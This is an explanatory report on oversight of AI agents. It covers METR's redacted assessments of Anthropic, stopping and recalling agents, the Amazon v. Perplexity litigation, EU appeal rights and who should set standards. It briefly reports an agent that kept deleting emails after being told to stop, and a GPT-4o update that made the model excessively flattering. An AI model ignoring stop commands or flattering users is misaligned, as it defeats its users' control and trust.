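These terms were new. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text of its summary. In October, Anthropic still had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because METR had agreed to do the review before the new access began. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

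On 14 October METR also published its general approach to risk assessment, under which it may disclose that a company has redacted a report and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR took no payment for any of the work in the table.

| METR's work | Staff and time | Access | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | One month | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Could redact its own information or leave silently, but had no veto |
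| Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | Ten business days with the model | The model with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit the text |
| Misalignment review, published in October | Three authors, a "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact |
| Embedded team, from October | Six people, ongoing | Similar to an employee's | Can require some redactions, but has no veto |
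| Research acceleration, published in November | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | About 15 interviews and internal data | Could redact any non-public information |

Readers can at least see where a report has been redacted, whereas a veto can hide the whole report. What is missing determines whether they can still judge the conclusion, and METR's next assessment had large gaps.

### The November assessment and its redactions

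One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

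METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The public wording was not false, but a reader could easily have thought the company was well short of the threshold. METR could correct this impression only because it had seen both versions.

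METR then made its own estimate, working from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

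The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

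The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no auditor could use these numbers to certify whether progress had doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

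Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers".

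This reason is plausible. A rival could learn a lot from an account of which research methods were working at Anthropic and where the company was stuck, and someone who worries about a race between developers should not want Anthropic to publish that. But the same material would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and only Anthropic could decide what to remove. METR could describe the gaps in general terms but could not ask a neutral party to rule on them. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

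A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full text. Letting the committee read it in confidence would allow people who do not depend on Anthropic for access to compare the evidence with METR's conclusions, without revealing the material to Anthropic's competitors.

A company can also narrow an assessment without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway. METR had not reached any conclusion, so this doesn't show that the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. But a company has less need for a veto if it can drop checks after the assessment has started.

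METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Financial auditors face a stricter rule under the American accounting profession's code of conduct, which requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to leave that audit until the talks end.

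### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published seven weeks before the November assessment, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) answered the title question with a flat "No". Gyges was responding to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

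The two organisations also have financial connections. METR accepts no cash from AI companies, but it receives free tokens, which are the main product those companies sell. Gyges traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. According to Gyges, METR received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the funder expected the money to go to METR but acknowledges having no proof.

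METR is also small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can end METR's access if it dislikes the results, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement that gave a professional auditor enforceable powers.

METR is fairly well protected from financial pressure by AI companies. It refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. Its supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute and several large foundations, so no single AI company appears able to bankrupt it. METR is less well protected from the influence of personal ties. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, but an evaluator who discloses a friendship may still be reluctant to criticise the friend.

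An audit team is never as large as the company it examines. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about 27 person-weeks of work, while a company of 3,000 employees does 33,000 in the same period. A small team can still check one important claim if it chooses the right evidence, as METR did with the factor of two. But it could not watch for every ignored alert or unsafe shortcut, which is closer to what Amodei promised.

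METR's November publications suggest that it is not simply a friend of the company. It said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, reported that the company had removed most of the best evidence, and revealed the dropped check. But it also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This supports the part of Gyges's argument that is hardest to answer, which is that after an honest evaluator publishes a critical report, the company decides whether there will be another.

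METR has claimed less for itself than its critics say. It has said in the past that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. On that description, METR is a well-informed witness, which is useful but much less than a supervisor. Amodei's comparison is misleading about who holds the power, but Gyges goes too far in calling it a malicious lie, since Amodei presented the access as a voluntary commitment.

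### What financial auditors and bank supervisors can do

Financial auditing and bank supervision are two different models of outside examination. In both, the company usually pays the examiner but has much less control over it than Anthropic has over METR.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | Supervisor of a US national bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the examiner? | A committee of the company's board | The government | Anthropic, if METR agrees |
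| Who pays? | The company | The bank, through compulsory fees | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies free tokens |
| Who can dismiss the examiner? | The company, which must tell investors about the change and any recent disagreements | Not the bank | Anthropic can end access |
| Who sees the result? | The public sees the auditor's opinion but not the working papers | The bank and its supervisor, though formal orders are usually public | The public, apart from redactions |
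| What if the company won't fix a problem? | The auditor can publish an adverse opinion or resign | The supervisor can order changes and impose fines | METR can publish its criticism |

Paying for an examiner doesn't necessarily give a company control over it. National banks fund their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but an unhappy bank cannot withhold the money or choose a more lenient examiner from the same office. It can sometimes switch to another regulator by changing its legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. Payment is a greater threat to independence when the company also chooses the examiner and can offer it other business. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies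 they audit.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has some of the features that worried Congress, because Anthropic chose the firm, pays it and sells to it. METR's arrangement avoids the payment problem, but the company under review can still choose and dismiss the reviewer.

The 2002 law that followed Enron also created a public board that inspects audit firms. No such body inspects METR or Accenture as evaluators of AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science of these evaluations and the field's independence. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which it could do without a new law.

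Investors accept a financial auditor's short opinion without reading the working papers because settled accounting rules specify what the auditor must check and someone else inspects the auditor. AI evaluators have neither settled rules nor outside inspection, so readers have to judge their conclusions largely by the evidence they publish. Redactions therefore make an AI evaluation harder to trust than they would a financial audit. Bank supervisors publish even less than auditors do, but they can order a bank to change.

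Legal power doesn't guarantee a good result either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had the access, independence and authority that METR lacks, and they had found many of the bank's weaknesses, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding, so that the company being examined would not pay its evaluator directly. This would work better if the pool's managers also chose the evaluators. Some proposals go further and have governments license private verifiers. But even an evaluator with a public licence and a secure income would need a legal right to enter the company, see its records and complete any inquiry it starts.

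## Who can stop, correct or remove an agent, and how can that be appealed?

The user can stop a single run, and the deployer can cut the agent off from the company's systems. The provider can suspend a customer's account or withdraw a model that thousands of agents depend on. A platform such as a shop or a code-hosting site can block an agent, and a regulator can order a product off the market throughout a country or the EU. An auditor who finds an agent dangerous usually has no power to turn it off.

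Nobody has to justify pressing a stop button, which affects only one task. Because a recall affects every customer, the law requires reasons, hearings and deadlines. These requirements give a company that sells agents fairly strong rights when a regulator acts against it, but someone who loses an account, or whose order an agent cancels, can often do little more than file a complaint.

### Stopping a run and revoking access

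A stop button mainly helps a user who is watching the agent, because people normally press it when something on the screen looks wrong. It works within seconds if the software around the model ends the run. Typing "stop" into the chat is less reliable, because the model has to read the message and act on it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had kept deleting emails after she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer that hosted it and end the process there.

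Even a stop button that works does not undo what the agent has already done. It also may not stop jobs the agent has started elsewhere, such as a scheduled task, a second agent or an order waiting in a supplier's queue. People who don't run the agent have no button to press. When an agent called MJ Rathbun wrote about Scott Shambaugh, he had to ask its anonymous operator to shut it down.

A deployer can go further and revoke the credentials, account or model access that the agent needs, as it might after an alert, a complaint or an unexplained bill. How quickly this stops the agent depends on the credentials. Many agents carry an access token, a digital pass that expires after a set time. Some services check each token with its issuer, so a revocation takes effect at the next request, while others accept any token that has not expired. The purchasing agent takes 1,200 actions a day, or 50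 an hour if it works around the clock. If its tokens last an hour and the supplier doesn't check them with the issuer, the agent could take up to 50 more actions after the company revokes its access. With five-minute tokens, it could take about four.

Revocation also misses credentials the company has forgotten or never knew about. An agent may keep working by using a password it saved in a file, or through another agent to which it passed its access.

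When a deployer revokes an agent's access, any appeal stays inside the company. Dana Reed, the buyer who uses the purchasing agent, can ask her manager to restore it, but a supplier that relies on its orders has a say only if a contract provides one. The company should decide beforehand who may restore access. If the person who most needs the agent's output can do so alone, they may soon restart an agent that a colleague stopped for a good reason.

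### When a provider suspends an account or withdraws a model

Providers suspend accounts for breaches of their usage policies, suspected fraud and unpaid bills. An agent that runs on a hosted model needs a reply from the provider's servers at every step, so a suspension halts it almost at once. Providers take longer to notice a problem, because they see the model's messages but not necessarily their effect on the customer's systems. A determined operator can also switch to another provider. MJ Rathbun's operator already switched between several companies' models, so a suspension by one would have achieved little.

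Suspending an account can also stop agents that did nothing wrong. If a company runs twenty agents through one account and one of them sends spam, the suspension stops the other nineteen as well, perhaps including one that schedules hospital deliveries. A provider can avoid this by blocking a single agent's key, but only if the customer gave each agent its own.

Withdrawing a model affects far more people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Users did not have to install anything because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. But a provider that replaces a model also changes every agent built on it, including those that worked well.

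Anthropic and OpenAI let suspended customers appeal through an online form. The provider's own staff decide the appeal, often using records that the customer has not seen, and the account normally stays suspended during the appeal. A customer who loses can go to arbitration or court, but the contract usually gives the provider wide freedom to suspend accounts and limits the compensation it owes. A small business that has built its ordering system around one provider's agent therefore has little protection.

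### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run their own copy of the model without connecting to the company again. The company can delete the download page or publish a safer version, but it cannot switch off copies on other people's computers or make anyone install the replacement.

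In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and share the result under another name.

The AI Act distinguishes withdrawing a system, which keeps it from reaching new customers, from recalling it, which means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer of open weights can comply with an order to withdraw them, but it can comply with a recall order only as far as deployers cooperate, and it may not know who they are.

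Other people can still stop an agent that runs on open weights. The owner of the computer can shut it down, a cloud company can end the rental, and an email service or bank can close the account the agent uses. Each can stop only the copies that depend on its computer or service. Open weights also protect deployers from losing a model they rely on. A hospital that runs its own copy won't lose access because a provider suspends its account by mistake.

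Nobody can reverse a release of model weights, so checks have to come before it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that people remain able to take over from a system, reduce what it can do, roll it back and shut it down. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of these options for copies it does not run.

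Few governments seem ready to fill the gap. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it could have missed powers that governments do not publicise.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A platform can block an agent without knowing who built it or which model it uses, but it has to recognise the agent first. That is difficult when the agent works through the user's own browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes a complaint in which Amazon alleges that Perplexity evaded a technical block within 24 hours in August 2025.

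Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking "affirmative steps to conceal" what the agent was doing, and it sued four days later. According to Payments Dive, Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", including an assistant who acts for you.

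Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It had a helpful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

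In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's agent Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News. She ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it could take effect on 17 March, so the agent could keep shopping during the appeal.

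On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Its decision depended on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on where to go next.
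4. The user's browser sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's directly, and the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different view, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in itself, according to Stockopedia. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make people who use an AI browser criminals. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

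Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, so it did not rule that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. Another law firm, Cooley, says the result could be different for an agent that is more autonomous or whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The judges also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*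 (2026).

Contract law may be a stronger basis for Amazon's case. Ropes & Gray gives the example of LinkedIn, which lost an appeal under the same hacking law against hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's site. LinkedIn later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement. But Amazon's terms on agents apply to customers who use agents, not to third parties like Perplexity, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon could therefore enforce those terms most easily against its own customers. In the same comments on McCarthy's analysis, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue them.

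Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so it did not decide the case, which is now back in the district court. If Amazon can show that the judges misunderstood how the servers communicate, it could also undermine their reasoning on access.

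### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's personal agent Muse, without waiting for a judgment. It began doing so on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a message that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' passwords. When it launched Muse, Meta said the agent "has no visibility" into passwords or payment methods.

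Meta's legal position may be weaker than Perplexity's. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If Meta's servers send the requests to Amazon, Meta cannot rely on the fact that decided Perplexity's appeal.

Amazon has a reasonable security argument, since fraud is harder to detect when a shop cannot tell customers from agents. It also has a commercial motive, because an agent that goes straight to a product may ignore advertisements, which earned Amazon $68 billion last year, according to TechSpot. The company is also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

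The dispute gives agent makers a reason not to identify their agents. Identification lets a platform apply sensible limits to an agent, but it also makes the agent easy to exclude for any reason. Wu (2026) argues in a legal commentary for presuming that agents are authorised. A narrower compromise would require agents to identify themselves and large platforms to give a reason for refusing them. Under either rule, someone would have to judge whether a platform's reason was good enough, and at present that is usually a court.

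### What a regulator can order

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority checks whether an AI system complies with the Act when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter limit.

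If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It must tell the Commission and the other EU countries, which have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. Otherwise the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take suitable steps of their own.

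This procedure depends on which rules are in force. The Act's oversight duty does not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027, so an authority cannot find one in breach of it before then. It could still act against a banned practice, such as harmful manipulation.

Article 93 gives the Commission similar powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers.

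Article 93 sets no deadline, so the Commission could spend months in dialogue while a model stays on sale. The Commission's powers may also not cover models that companies use only for research, which is the main dispute in the planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Regulators can move much faster under other laws. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The order worked quickly because one company ran the service, whereas an order about a downloaded model would have had to reach everyone who held a copy.

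The US federal government has no comparable general power to recall AI agents, though regulators can recall particular products that contain AI.

### What correcting an agent involves

Changing an agent's permissions is usually the quickest way to correct it. The purchasing company can set an hourly spending cap or block new suppliers within minutes, without help from the provider. This limits what a faulty agent can do, but the agent remains just as likely to choose the wrong valve.

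Changing the model may deal with the cause, but it takes longer and can introduce new faults, so someone has to test the result. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States, mostly through a software update, to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough.

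Reversing past actions is often the hardest part, because other people have already relied on them. If the purchasing agent misreads orders for six hours before anyone stops it, the company has 300 actions to check. Checking them at two minutes each takes ten hours, and some suppliers will already have shipped the goods. A company can cancel an order or restore a database from a backup, but reconsidering a rejected job application may not help much if the employer has since hired someone else.

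Anyone who orders a correction therefore has to say which of these they want. An authority that uses Article 79 against a recruitment agent would aim to make the system comply. The seller could do that by changing how the agent ranks future candidates, without anyone having to reconsider those it had already rejected.

### Who can appeal, and to whom

| Decision | Who can challenge it | Where they can go | Does it stay in force meanwhile? |
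|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer revokes an agent's access | The employee who uses it | A manager | Yes |
| Provider suspends an account | The account holder | The provider's staff, then arbitration or court | Usually |
| Platform suspends an account | The account holder | The platform's staff, sometimes a certified dispute body in the EU, or a court | Usually |
| Platform blocks an agent's developer | The developer | The platform informally, or a court | Yes, unless a court intervenes |
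| National authority orders a correction or recall | The company under the order | A national court | Depends on national law |
| Commission restricts a model | The provider | The EU's General Court | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
| Deployer relies on an agent's harmful decision | The affected person | The deployer, a data protection authority or a court | Usually |

In the EU, affected people get their strongest rights from data protection law. If a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, and the legal basis is a contract or the person's consent, that person has the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result. They can also complain to a data protection authority or sue. The human's involvement has to be substantive. In April 2023 a Dutch appeals court ruled that Uber had closed several drivers' accounts largely by automated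 means, and that its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules under which a human must decide whether to suspend or close the account of a platform worker, such as a courier. The worker can also ask for a review and must get a written answer within two weeks.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Someone subject to a significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system can ask the deployer how the system was involved and what the main elements of the decision were, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation could help them appeal elsewhere, but Article 86 does not entitle them to a new decision. The right will also have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

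Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or company can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act. This matters to a supplier whose order is cancelled by an agent, because the supplier cannot rely on data protection law. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the Act does not entitle the supplier to a ruling or compensation.

People who lose an account may be able to challenge the decision under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 20, online platforms must give users at least six months to challenge a suspension, free of charge, and cannot decide the challenge using software alone. Under Article 21, users can then take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision does not bind the platform.

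These rights have gaps when an agent is involved. They apply to platforms that spread users' information to the public, such as a marketplace or a code-hosting site, and most small companies are exempt. An AI provider whose agent replies only to its own customer will usually fall outside them. The suspensions they cover are those based on information the user supplied, such as an illegal listing. A marketplace that suspended a shopper for letting an agent log in could argue that this was conduct, not information. The shopper would have a good reply if the agent had posted something, but a weaker one if it had only browsed and bought.

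Providers under a regulator's order have much clearer rights. A national authority must give its exact reasons and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this in an emergency. A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court within two months. The decision stays in force during the case, but the provider can ask the court to suspend it if waiting for a judgment would cause serious harm. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

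### An agent blocked after a disputed purchase

Suppose a shopper in Dublin asks an agent to replace a broken coffee grinder for less than €100, and the agent orders an €890 espresso machine from an online marketplace. The shopper disputes the card payment. The marketplace then blocks the agent and suspends the shopper's account.

The shopper can probably get the money back without proving anything about the agent. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days of delivery, although they may have to pay the return postage. The card dispute is less certain to succeed. A bank must quickly refund a payment the customer did not authorise, but it could argue that the shopper authorised this one by giving the agent access to the card.

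A refund does not restore the shopper's account. The shopper can appeal as the account holder, but the agent cannot, because it is not a legal person. The agent's provider cannot use the marketplace's complaints procedure unless it has its own account or contract. It could negotiate or sue, as Amazon and Perplexity have done.

The shopper first needs to know why the marketplace acted. If it suspected fraud, the shopper's original instruction and the record of the order would help show an honest mistake. If it bans all unauthorised agents, those records may not matter, and the shopper has to argue that the rule is unfair or does not apply. The agent's provider probably holds the instruction, while the marketplace holds the order record and its reasons for acting. The shopper can ask both for copies of their personal data, but each normally has a month to answer.

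The shopper first appeals to the marketplace's staff. If that fails and the Digital Services Act covers the suspension, a certified dispute body can review the case. The shopper can sue as a last resort, though few people would do so over a shopping account. The shopper may also try to contest an automated suspension under data protection law, but would have to show that it had a significant effect. A trader whose income depends on sales on the site could show this more easily.

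The account normally stays suspended while the shopper appeals. Perplexity kept its agent running during its own appeal because a court paused the order against it, but a shopper is unlikely to get a similar pause. If the shopper's case goes to a dispute body, they could be locked out for more than three months.

The marketplace could reduce the damage by restoring the shopper's account at once and either keeping only the agent out or letting it back in with a spending limit. If the agent makes 20 purchases in 90 days and gets 1% of them as badly wrong as this one, the expected loss is about €178. A limit of €100 per purchase would reduce that to at most €20. A spending limit would not contain the harm from an agent suspected of stealing passwords, so the marketplace would have good reason to keep that agent out until someone had investigated.

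### Proposals for an independent appeal body

No independent body in the EU, the United States or the UK exists specifically to hear appeals about AI agents. Wikipedia's appeal procedure for blocked bots is closer to this than most, but the site's own volunteers decide the appeals, and the procedure covers only edits to Wikipedia.

Proposals so far mostly concern AI in general. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended that the UK explore an AI ombudsman to help people harmed by AI who did not know which regulator to ask. The ombudsman could take complaints about agents, but the proposal did not give operators a way to challenge a platform's block.

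Existing bodies offer different models for appeals. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, and Meta has promised to obey, but Meta set up the board and funds it through a trust. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has more legal force because its final decision binds the financial firm if the consumer accepts it. It is also free for consumers. A British shopper could already use it to dispute an agent's payment with a bank, but not to bring a complaint against the agent's provider or a shop that blocked the agent.

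An appeal body for agents would have to deal with several companies. In the Dublin case, it would need records from both the provider and the marketplace, and the power to restore an account or allow limited access before its final decision. Qiao and colleagues argue that each party's responsibility should depend on its actual control over models, interfaces and permissions, its access to information and its ability to respond. The same test could help the body decide who should repair the harm. For example, the provider might have to fix how the agent handles price limits, while the marketplace might have to lift the suspension.

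Companies would have some fair objections. An agent can write appeals far faster than anyone can read them, so the body would have to require an identifiable person to bring each case. A platform that has found an attack also cannot wait for permission to block it, so it could block the agent first and justify the decision within a few days. Some security evidence would have to stay confidential, or attackers could learn from the appeals how to avoid the next block.

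## Who should set the criteria, and how can the criteria be challenged?

A successful appeal changes one decision but usually leaves the underlying rule in place. If the marketplace restores the Dublin shopper's account but keeps its ban on unauthorised agents, it can suspend the next shopper for the same reason. Anyone who thinks the ban itself is wrong has to persuade whoever wrote it, or someone who can overrule them.

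People disagree about who should set the criteria for adequate oversight. The main candidates are the companies that build agents, governments, private verifiers licensed by a government, and the people who live and work with agents. Each can be judged by whether it knows enough, whether it suffers the consequences of its errors, and whether anyone can remove or overrule it.

### The case for companies

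Supporters of company control argue that the people who build agents understand them best, and that the technology changes faster than officials can write rules. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI rules right but that the industry roughly could. Companies do have an advantage in speed. For example, OpenAI had a new rule on monitoring its tests in place within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

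They also expect customers, insurers and investors to punish a careless company. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes how markets can reduce AI risk by measuring and pricing it, under arrangements that range from self-governance to government mandates. For example, an insurer could charge more to cover an agent that makes payments without approval. But this works only if the harm costs the company money. If an agent wrongly cancels an order with a supplier, the supplier can't punish the agent's provider by switching to a competitor, because it was never the provider's customer.

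Companies also know less than this argument assumes. OpenAI underestimated its own research model, and no provider can know which cheap valve a particular hospital depends on.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that engineers can safely set a standard when everyone agrees on the goal. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But many choices about AI involve values on which people differ, such as how many good applicants a recruitment agent may wrongly reject to save a recruiter an hour. Even a perfectly informed company could not settle that question through its expertise in language models.

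### The case for governments

A government can impose criteria on a company that would never adopt them voluntarily, and voters in a democracy can remove that government. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* in 2024 that governments need institutions with the technical expertise and authority to act quickly on AI.

China's government has shown that officials can write technical tests, at least for chatbots, despite the usual objection that they can't. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. If a government set a similar minimum refusal rate for human overseers, Anthropic's paid testers would fail almost any such minimum.

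Precise numbers can still be poor criteria. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the Chinese standard affects the quality and cost of the systems. A developer could also train a model to pass the question bank without making it much safer. The Chinese public cannot vote out the officials who chose the numbers.

Democratic governments have had more trouble with political will. The US Senate's talks stalled, and EU legislators postponed the AI Act's oversight duty. Regulators also have a reason to be too strict, because they get blamed when an agent they approved causes a disaster, but rarely when an overcautious rule keeps a useful agent out of a hospital. Lobbying pushes them to be more lenient, so it is hard to predict whether a government's criterion will be too strict or too weak.

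### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want governments to choose the goals and private regulators to compete over how to reach them. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
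3. The government requires each AI company to hire a licensed regulator, though the company chooses which one and can switch.
4. The regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the company and can penalise it.
5. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

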